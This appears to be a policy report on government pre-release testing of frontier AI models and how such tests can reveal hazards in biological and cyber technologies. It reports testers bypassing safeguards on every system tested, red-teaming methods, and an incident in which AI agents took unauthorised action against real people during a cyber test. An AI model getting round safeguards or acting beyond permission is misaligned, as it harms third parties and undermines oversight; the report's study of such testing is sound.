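# Government testing of AI models before release as a way to find risks in the technologies AI enables

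## What governments test before release, and what this can show about other technologies

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that AI coding agents, which are AI models that write and run programs by themselves, can rebuild some functions of specialised biological software from the papers that describe it. Each attempt cost tens of dollars. The experiment, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used software that designs proteins and other molecules. Some developers of such software publish a description but keep the program closed, for commercial reasons or because someone might misuse it. Keeping it closed gives less protection if an agent can build a substitute from the description. However, the researchers supplied the training data, and no agent clearly reproduced the most complex of the three tools.

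The researchers learned something about biological software by testing AI models. Governments now test advanced AI models, often before public release, partly in the hope of learning more about other technologies in this way. AISI does this work in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Department of Commerce, does it in the United States. Both test whether a new model makes dangerous work in biology, chemistry or computer intrusion easier. Can testing an AI model reveal dangers in another technology?

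### The terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. A *pre-deployment test* takes place before the developer releases the model to the public, such as the joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024. A test whose results appear only after release may or may not have been a pre-deployment test. The rebuilding experiment was not one, because it used models that were already available.

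An *enabled technology* is a technology other than the AI model itself that the model makes easier to build, use or misuse. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested seven AI agents and found that they could choose biological design tools, the enabled technology in this case, and begin to operate them. A *derivative hazard* is a danger that arises in an enabled technology because of what an AI model can do, even if the technology itself does not change. For example, a design program that only a trained specialist could run becomes more dangerous once an agent can run it for anybody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same point about biology in general, that AI can lower the expertise that existing capabilities require without advancing the science.

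*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use. In one study in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol in virology, compared with a group that had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the figure is easy to misread. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54 per cent with AI; if 2 per cent had, it would mean about 9 per cent. (Both starting rates are invented for the illustration.)

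Testers compare a model's result with a *baseline*, such as the scores of human experts. Experts, most of them with doctorates, scored 38 per cent on AISI's open-ended biology questions and 48 per cent on its chemistry questions. A model that scores 50 per cent on either set has therefore beaten the experts, though the score looks poor by itself.

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the software around one model, and its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points without any change to the model itself.

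*Safeguards* are a developer's measures against misuse, such as refusals and filters. They can also block testing. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in their experiment, the model refused the task. For this reason, developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 statement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A test without safeguards measures what someone could get from the model after defeating them. This matters because AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

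### Five kinds of test

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), its founding statement on method, named four techniques. By the end of 2025, AISI listed five techniques for measuring capabilities, along with studies of how AI affects its users, such as whether they become emotionally dependent on it.

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. AISI's biology and chemistry sets each hold more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. Other AI models mark the answers against rubrics written by subject experts, and AISI checks the automatic marks against human ones. Because testers can put the same questions to every new model, the sets show trends well. On an early set of 101 microbiology questions, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. The sets show little about what a person could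 do with the answers. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) warns against drawing strong claims from automated testing alone.

Long written tasks require a model to produce a whole piece of work, such as the full protocol for a laboratory experiment. The marking scale has ten points, and a score below five means that the protocol lacks something essential. AISI also checked a selection of the protocols in a real laboratory, which is some evidence that the marks reflect how well the protocols work in practice. A model that scores well can put its knowledge together in the right order, but a novice may still be unable to carry out a protocol that would work for a trained biologist.

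In agent tasks, the model has tools and must act, often over many steps. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks on which a model can try an attack, and hides short pieces of text called flags at successive stages of the attack so that testers can see how far the model gets. *ReproBAIT* also uses agent tasks. These tasks come closest to showing what a model can do without human help, but the settings are simplified, and a model that succeeds in one may fail in the real world. The score also depends on how much computation the testers allow, as AISI found in 2026 when it raised the limits.

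In expert red-teaming, a specialist works with the model for an extended time. The specialist may follow the steps of a set scenario, or start from a broad goal (AISI's example is "make a lot of money") and see how far the model can take it. This tests the model in depth and can reveal unexpected behavior. However, experts are expensive and AISI usually tries each scenario only once, so a success shows that an outcome is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen.

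Human uplift studies compare people who have an AI model with people who have other tools, such as a search engine. Of the five kinds of test, these come closest to measuring what officials want to know, which is how much difference the model makes. But they are slow, and AISI considers it impractical to run them for every capability of concern. Because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to do the harmful task itself, researchers choose a harmless task that resembles it, and then have to argue that the two are similar enough.

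In 2024, AISI described a pilot arrangement that limits the cost of testing by running tests in tiers. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. A worrying or surprising result leads to another week or two of hand-designed elicitation and some red-teaming. A large jump in capability leads to full red-teaming and perhaps a human trial, which can take several more weeks. The arrangement is sensible, but if the automated tests miss a capability, nobody runs the more thorough ones. AISI called this an open scientific question.

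### Confirming, measuring and discovering

How much people learn from a test depends on what they already believed. Often the test confirms a hazard they suspected. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argued before the *ReproBAIT* results came out that agents with strong coding skills could speed up the development of biological AI models, and that developers of risky biological models should check who their users are. The experiment then showed agents doing part of what GovAI had feared. The result would not have surprised anyone who had read the paper, but observed evidence is more useful to officials than an argument.

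Failure to confirm is weaker evidence than confirmation. The agents in *ReproBAIT* had twelve hours and one graphics processor for each attempt, and they did badly with the most complex tool. When the researchers ran that tool's own published training code within the same limits, it failed completely. The agents' poor results may reflect these limits as much as their ability.

Testers need a baseline to measure the size of a hazard, and they have not always had one. Before the summit of November 2023, AISI worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to assess whether AI models could help a novice attack a computer system. The firm's experts broke an attack into discrete tasks and judged the models' performance on each, but no group of people attempted the tasks without AI. AISI could conclude only that models might help with a limited number of tasks. The virology study had such a group,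 so it could estimate how much AI helped. The confidence interval, from 2.8 to 7.9, was wide, but its lower end was well above no effect.

A test can also reveal something nobody was looking for. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. They investigated and found that AI agents had taken sustained action, without permission, against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes. The discovery came more from people watching the network than from any test score. Because it concerned the agents' own conduct, it is a doubtful example of a new derivative hazard.

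AISI's tests are likely to confirm known risks more often than they reveal new ones, because AISI designs them around specific pathways to harm that its staff have already mapped. AISI has good reason to work this way. Harm usually requires a risk chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed, and a model's score on one step means little until someone has worked out the others. Many of those steps depend on things outside the model, such as materials, skills or the target's defences. Inferring a danger in another technology from a model's test results therefore also requires people who know that technology.

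### How governments came to test, and why

AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023, when the British government launched it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Nine leading companies agreed there to work with governments on tests before and after release, and the first pre-deployment tests had begun by the following February, according to Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report by its chair. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test jointly. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute that August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*, and the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release later that year. AISI, originally the AI Safety Institute, took its present name in February 2025 and had studied more than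 30 systems by that December. In May 2026 the American institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed over 40 evaluations by that point. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models, although a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI might lose early access to those companies' models. By November the American centre had been renamed again, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

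Developers also test their models, and they know them better than any outsider. AISI asks for discussions with a company's own evaluators before and during its tests. Governments have a distinct reason to repeat the work, because only they can draw on secret intelligence. To judge whether a capability matters, a tester may need to know which groups are trying to do harm and where they get stuck, and intelligence and defence agencies hold much of that information. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the American government can take part.

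A more familiar reason for government testing is independence. A company that tests its own product chooses which risks to examine and has a financial interest in the results. AISI describes its role as a "secondary check". It is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not aim to declare any system safe. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Its independence is therefore limited, because it relies on the goodwill of the firms it checks. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential to keep developers from tailoring their models to the tests, so outsiders must take much of its work on trust. These reasons for government testing come mostly from a testing body itself, and they would be more persuasive with published cases in which a state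 test caught something a developer had missed.

Comparing models from different companies may matter most for derivative hazards. A developer can study its own unreleased models, but seldom its rivals'. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all worked with AISI on testing their most advanced models, so AISI can give each model the same tasks and see whether only one product has a capability or the whole field does. If only one model can do something dangerous, its developer can add a safeguard. In *ReproBAIT*, however, all four models that attempted the simplest tool came close to or exceeded the original's score, and two of the four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. No AI company could remove that hazard by itself, and the makers of biological software had the most reason to hear of it.

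## Deciding which technologies to test for

No laboratory can test a model against every technology the model might make more dangerous, because each technology needs its own tasks, baseline and specialist staff. To choose among them, an assessor has to work out who would use a capability and what other obstacles that person would face.

### From a capability to a danger

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) begins with an actor, a target and a vector, which is the means of attack. It then estimates how many such actors exist, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attempt does. AI can change any of the four. If a model leads ten times as many people to try, it adds to the danger even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

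The assessor has to name the actor first, because the same help is more useful to some people than to others. A good laboratory protocol may help a graduate student with access to a lab a lot, and be no use to a state programme that already has its own. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that evaluators often leave the actor unstated, and proposes that they write down six attributes before a test begins: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would help because companies' policies describe actors in different terms. According to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", OpenAI's to novices, and Google DeepMind's to actors with low to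 medium resources. A rich group of beginners would fall under OpenAI's wording but not Google DeepMind's.

The assessor next sets out the risk chain. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. The bottlenecks are the stages where most actors of the chosen type would fail today without AI. Assessors can also identify bottlenecks by cost. Murray and colleagues describe a study of cyber attacks that counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the attacker's total resources, and then measured how much AI reduced the cost of those steps.

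Designing a test makes sense only after that. RAND researchers designed one for a possible bottleneck in biology, the step from a digital design to physical DNA. They gave eight AI agents tasks from that part of the chain and found that performance varied among the models, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), a summary of their report. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Lab, links its biology tests both to stages of the chain and to the actors whom experts expected to benefit. The experts listed novices as beneficiaries of help with the build stage, but not of help with ideation and design.

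Many tests do not follow this order. Anterola and colleagues found that biology tests mostly measure ideation and parts of enhancement, while formulation and delivery have no agreed tests. This is probably because question sets can measure knowledge cheaply and safely, whereas a realistic test of the later stages would come close to the weapons work it was meant to prevent.

### A worked example

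The table uses invented numbers for an imaginary attack with four steps, A to D. Each number is the chance that one kind of actor completes a step after completing the steps before it. Multiplying the four numbers for one kind of actor gives its chance of completing the whole attack.

| Case | A | B | C | D | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| AI doubles B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
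| AI raises B, C and D by half | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.027 |
| D almost impossible, no AI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.00008 |
| D almost impossible, AI makes A, B and C certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Without AI, the actor succeeds 8 times in 1,000. If AI doubles the chance of success at any one of steps B, C or D, the chance for the whole chain doubles to 16 in 1,000. The chance of success at A is already 0.8 and can rise only to 1, so help at A can raise the chance for the whole chain by at most a quarter, to 10 in 1,000. Testers who measure only step A, perhaps because it is the easiest to measure, are measuring the step where AI can increase the risk least.

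The last two rows show what happens when the chance of completing one step stays near zero. An AI model that makes A, B and C certain multiplies the overall chance by 12.5, but the actor still succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, because a chain can never be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. If the model instead helped only with D, and raised its chance from 0.001 to 0.1, the overall chance would rise a hundredfold.

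Setting thresholds one test at a time can miss the combined effect shown in the third row. A 50% rise at a single step might worry nobody, but three such rises more than triple the total. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this argument about ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins. It argues that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps in a standard chain, in effect shortening it. This is a response to the view that a biological tool matters only if it changes the whole chain by itself. The mathematics is sound enough, but the paper acknowledges that the choice of those four steps was subjective.

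Real chains are more complicated than the example, mostly in ways that make the simple product of the steps' probabilities too low. An attacker may have more than one way past a step. For example, an intruder can get into a computer network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a flaw in the software. If each route works one time in ten and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.19. Anterola and colleagues think that acquisition and delivery in the biological chain may also offer alternatives, in which case a bottleneck there would protect less than it seems to.

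Skill also carries over from one step to the next. Suppose half of all teams are skilled enough to complete two steps every time, and the other half always fail at both. The average success rate at each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but half of the teams complete both steps. The success rate at each step therefore has to be estimated for the same kind of actor, assuming that actor succeeded at the earlier steps.

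### Novices, experts and coding agents

According to GovAI, biosecurity researchers at first divided the dangers of AI into two groups. General chatbots would "raise the floor" by giving novices access to knowledge that experts already had, while specialised biological models would "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design something worse than anyone could before. In the terms of the worked example, help for novices raises the chance of success at existing steps, possibly for a great many people. Help for experts mainly increases the damage from a success, or makes it possible to complete a chain of steps that nobody could complete before.

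AI help for novices and AI help for experts need different kinds of test. Human uplift studies suit novices, but it is much harder to find a baseline for something no expert has done. Anterola and colleagues note that many current biology tests concern novices rather than experts. Help for experts may therefore be watched less closely, although a state or a well-funded group would have more use for it.

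Coding agents make it harder to separate technologies that help novices from those that extend what specialists can do, because an agent that runs a design tool for a novice can also let a specialist try far more designs than before. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that non-experts may use agents to assemble or adapt new tools for narrow tasks, which gives them access to work that used to require expertise. Agents can also help people weaken the safeguards on specialised models. In a small case study by GovAI, an AI engineer with no background in biology did so over a weekend with a coding agent, though the researchers thought the risk was most likely low because better models were already public.

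In a RAND study, Lee and colleagues had AI agents operate two biological tools, and varied the amount of biological detail in the instructions to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail did not reliably improve the results. The tasks were simple, but if the finding holds for harder ones, knowing a lot of biology may help a user less than testers assume, and a test that sorts its subjects into novices and experts may be sorting them by the wrong skill.

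Even an AI agent that writes excellent code will be stuck if a harmful tool needs data that nobody has collected. GovAI estimates that training AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. But the public database it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. GovAI regards data as a strong bottleneck but does not know how far this holds across different problems in biology.

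### Biology and computer intrusion compared

Zhang reports that nearly all AI companies' published safety policies set thresholds for two kinds of misuse: computer attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Biology and computer intrusion are very different subjects to study.

Computer attacks can do harm faster than biological ones. Software can attack many targets at once and start again within seconds of failing, and Anterola and colleagues warn that the volume of attacks may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many criminals there are. A biological attack requires someone to obtain materials and work with them, which takes time and gives the authorities chances to intervene. But the worst outcome of a biological attack is much worse. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of work at RAND, points out that a single pathogen that got past defenses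 could cause a global catastrophe.

The physical work is also the main reason a high score in biology may mean little in practice. Some stages need equipment, materials or manual skill, which limits what advice can achieve. A computer intrusion, by contrast, happens almost entirely in software, so an agent that can complete one in a realistic simulation has shown most of what it would need. It is uncertain how long the physical stages will remain an obstacle in biology. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, judges that physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening. Anterola and colleagues consider them reassuring only temporarily and say someone has to keep checking them, since laboratory automation may turn physical problems into software problems.

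Testers can also check results far more easily in cyber than in biology. They can run a 32-step simulated attack on a company network and see whether the agent reaches the end, but biology has no equivalent test. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that researchers have no observed rate of attempts or success, and must ask experts to imagine how a given actor would fare at each stage. As Murray and colleagues note, the absence of attacks does put an upper limit on the risk so far, but researchers can learn little from it about the separate steps. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that an auditor could apply now, but for biology they only describe the evidence that a threshold would need.

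Cyber data are better than biological data, but still not good. Anterola and colleagues put annual global losses from cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. An assessor trying to measure how much AI increases these losses therefore starts with a baseline that is uncertain by a factor of ten.

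Defenders can use the same capability more readily in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair the software, so the net danger is smaller than the attackers' gain, though nobody has measured by how much. Anterola and colleagues estimated that giving the public access to the most capable models would cause $67.9 billion a year in extra harm if defenders gained nothing. The estimate falls to $30.7 billion if defensive AI cancels three quarters of the harm from common crimes such as phishing. The inputs are the researchers' rough guesses, so the figures show only how much the result depends on defence. In biology, RAND's analysts think attackers have the advantage on nearly every count except access to money, tools and open science. AI can still help defenders there, for example by improving the screening of DNA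 orders, but better screening does not protect people who have already been exposed.

### The case against biological threat models

All of this assumes that the chains describe something real. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) objected that the two main stories about AI and biological weapons were largely speculative. In one, chatbots help people find information and plan an attack, and in the other, specialised biological tools help them design something harmful.

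The evidence that chatbots increase biological risk came from four small or poorly documented studies. The first had three groups of three or four students, and no comparison with people who used only the internet. RAND's study had 45 participants and OpenAI's had 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" without giving the number of participants. Three of the four studies involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Peppin and colleagues also pointed out that finding information is an early step, and that they knew of no experiment linking it to the later steps. They cited research on specialised tools in which AlphaFold's predictions were less useful for drug design than structures measured in the laboratory. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and recommended that researchers study the whole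 series of steps, concentrate on AI made for biology and use proper controls.

The criticism of the studies was fair, but a trial with 45 participants can easily miss a moderate effect, so the null results were weak evidence of both safety and danger. The conclusion was also about models that much stronger ones have since replaced. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the models give such help. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* goes further and argues that models can already guide motivated users. The argument relies on examples of what models can explain, and Anterola and colleagues observe that such examples,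 here and in similar work, do not demonstrate a complete path to a weapon.

Researchers have since followed some of the critics' advice. AISI's controlled virology study found that AI clearly helped people write protocols, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial, found no significant benefit in completing the laboratory work. RAND and AISI have also begun to test AI agents together with specialised biological tools. The objection about the whole chain still stands. According to Anterola and colleagues, no biology test yet covers every stage, has been validated by different companies and remains unmastered by the best models. Assessors can now say with some confidence that AI helps with planning, but much less about whether that help enables anyone to complete the remaining stages.

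### Hazards on nobody's list

A risk chain can include only steps that someone has thought of. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the chain method to cyberattacks, acknowledges that "unknown unknowns" would need a different approach. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (August 2025) set the problem aside for biology because nobody had yet credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting new routes to a weapon. In cybersecurity, AI systems do make new discoveries. Anterola and colleagues cite one that reported 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, although software flaws were already a recognized type of hazard.

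Governments faced this problem before AI. In 1972 the US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment to give it early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies, and in 1995 it closed the office by ending its funding. Most of the office's studies began with a request from a congressional committee, so it usually examined a hazard only after someone was worried about it. The British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

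Pre-deployment testing partly addresses the Collingridge dilemma because it can produce evidence while a developer can still alter or withhold the model. But the same test may come very late for the technology the model enables. For example, testers might find that an agent can misuse a design program that thousands of people have already downloaded and nobody can recall.

Assessors can reason backwards from a harm or forwards from a capability, and the direction also affects what a programme can find. A fault tree starts with a known disaster and traces its causes, which can reveal new routes to that disaster but never a new disaster. An event tree starts with an initiating event and follows its possible consequences, so an assessor who started with a new capability could in principle find a harm that nobody had listed. However, the branches soon become too numerous to test. A programme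 could reasonably devote most of its effort to known routes from capability to harm and keep some for open-ended red-teaming.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. AISI and CAISI seem to do little public work on radiological and nuclear weapons, perhaps because governments prefer to do that testing in secret. The European list has no separate entry for drones or industrial robots. Leaving them out may be right if AI does not affect the step that stops a would-be attacker, but an official would have to work through the steps of an attack to know.

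The programmes also have gaps within the areas they cover. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an AI agent and a biological tool may together have capabilities that neither shows when tested alone. In April 2026, GovAI found that most leading AI companies tested whether their models gave out biological information or operated biological tools, but did not appear to study systematically whether the models could modify or build such tools. The tools themselves receive even less attention. Lee and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,100 released since 2019, and GovAI quotes a separate estimate that developers ran biosecurity tests before fewer than 2.5 per cent of biological model releases.

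## Choosing who runs the tests and on what terms

An official who has chosen a hazard needs a body that can test for it. That body needs experts in both the hazard and AI, access to a company's model, and sometimes secret information. Six kinds of body test frontier models or could do so, but each lacks at least one of these.

### The candidates

AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In mid-2026 it reported annual funding of £66 million, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Its chief technology officer and chief scientist are both former OpenAI employees. That background helps them get the most out of a model, though it is fair to ask how hard they will be on former colleagues. AISI also has ties to British intelligence. Adam Beaumont, then its interim director,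 had been chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell have since taken over, and signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors.

The American centre is on its third name. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super Intelligence" here means AI of any kind. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026 that an executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to use the term. Most of the centre's agreements and published work use the name CAISI, so it remains the more convenient label.

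CAISI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and NIST lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its main subjects. But the centre must also defend American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and help the United States dominate international standards. These duties conflict because a bad test result for an American model is bad publicity for an American export. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, largely because people had stopped trusting it to do both.

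CAISI is also poorly funded. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, part of it a loan from a federal technology fund. AISI gets nearly six times as much, at $1.30 to the pound. IFP estimated that even a limited version of the centre, running basic evaluations and setting baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. The administration seems to agree that it needs about that much. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, partly for work on cyber, chemical and biological threats. Congress had not decided on the request when Gates and Szakal presented it in June.

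NIST lists two documents issued under the centre's new name: a guide to handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It also lists several assessments of Chinese models from 2026. The November report by ABC News that the centre had stopped publishing its research therefore needs some qualification. However, the list appears to include no 2026 assessment of a leading American model, which is the kind of result an outsider would most like to see.

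The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's secret networks. It probably knows more about computer intrusion than any civilian institute, and it can keep a dangerous result secret. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so a model that finds software flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. The agency might be slow to tell a software maker about a flaw it would rather exploit. This is a conflict of interest, though not evidence that the NSA has acted on it.

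The case for specialist testers is strongest for nuclear weapons, because much of what a tester needs to know is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in April 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that NNSA and the national laboratories had helped it build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. The classifier was right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests, and Anthropic began running it on real conversations. The arrangement let the company use government knowledge without publishing it. However, outsiders cannot easily check the 96 per cent figure, and the arrangement depended on Anthropic's willingness to cooperate.

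The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the six that can demand access to a model. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only one of its units dealt with AI safety, so it has to buy much of its specialist knowledge. That year the Commission sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work, including on chemical, biological and cyber risks.

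Governments can also hire a company or use a test that a company has built. Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services, has produced a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. Using such a benchmark saves a government from assembling its own chemists and question writers, and several agencies can use the same one. But firms like Scale AI also sell to AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta, which makes AI models, bought 49 per cent of the company. If a government used a Scale AI benchmark to test a model from one of Meta's competitors, it would want its own experts to check the questions and the marking first.

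| Body | Legal power over AI developers | Access to models | Staff and money | Specialist knowledge | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None | By agreement, often before release | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | AI, with outside experts on particular hazards | Publishes many results but keeps test details confidential | Publicly funded, but needs companies' goodwill |
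| CAISI | None | Agreements with five developers by May 2026 | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Measurement, with experts from other agencies | Leads unclassified tests; can also test in classified settings | Must also promote American AI |
| NSA | None under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Classified | Computer attack and defence | Classified | Separate from developers, but has its own use for hacking tools |
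| NNSA | None | By arrangement with Anthropic | Can call on the national laboratories | Nuclear weapons | Mostly classified | Publicly funded, but needs the company's cooperation |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access and fine | Models on the European market | Over 125 staff in 2025, few of them testers; about €9 million for contractors | Mostly bought in | Must protect trade secrets | A regulator, separate from developers |
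| Contractors such as Scale AI | None | Through the client or the developer | Depends on the contract | Depends on the firm | Set by the contract | May also work for developers |

The most practical arrangement is probably a permanent institute that borrows specialists from other agencies for each hazard. Much of the skill of testing a model is the same whether the subject is chemistry or hacking, so building it up separately in every agency would waste money. CAISI already has a version of this in the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government who, according to NIST, regularly give feedback on its work. But CAISI has little money of its own, and borrowed specialists can help only as much as their agencies allow.

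### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the leading role in cyber testing to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026 and printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with protecting American computer systems, for example by creating a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3, on model testing, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process.

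First, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, develop a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only one of those they consult.

Second, they set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The public does not know where it lies, because the whole benchmarking process is classified.

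The order gives the NSA's director the decisive role, but its wording leaves some doubt about what the director decides. One sentence covers the benchmarks, the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers and researchers. The next begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" and requires the director to consult other officials. The most natural reading is that the director sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) gives a third interpretation, that the agencies set the threshold and the director decides when to share assessments. If the first or third reading is right, the order does not specify who decides whether an individual model meets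 the threshold.

Third, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It does not have to ask.

Fourth, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore end at this limited release, not the public one. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September.

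Fifth, the government and the developer together choose the trusted partners who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A bank or an electricity company, for example, could use it to find flaws in its own software before criminals can use the same model.

The first two tiers of testing in AISI's 2024 arrangement take up to four weeks, so they just fit within thirty days. A human uplift study would take longer, but the order does not call for one.

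The order's benchmarks cover cyber but not biology. A model that gave a novice excellent help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and nothing in Section 3 would bring it to the government's attention. A model that good at biology may well be good enough at writing code to be covered anyway. Even then, the order requires agencies to measure only what the model can do in a computer attack. Biological testing stays with CAISI, under its own agreements and small budget.

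This emphasis fits the order's purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an order that treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and most of the order's provisions are about securing computers. An agency that finds a dangerous cyber capability can also do something useful in 30 days, such as repairing its own systems, while it could do much less about a biological danger in that time. But the order also determines which models get special attention from the government, and an official who took "covered" to mean "dangerous" would overlook biological danger, the hazard with the worst possible outcome.

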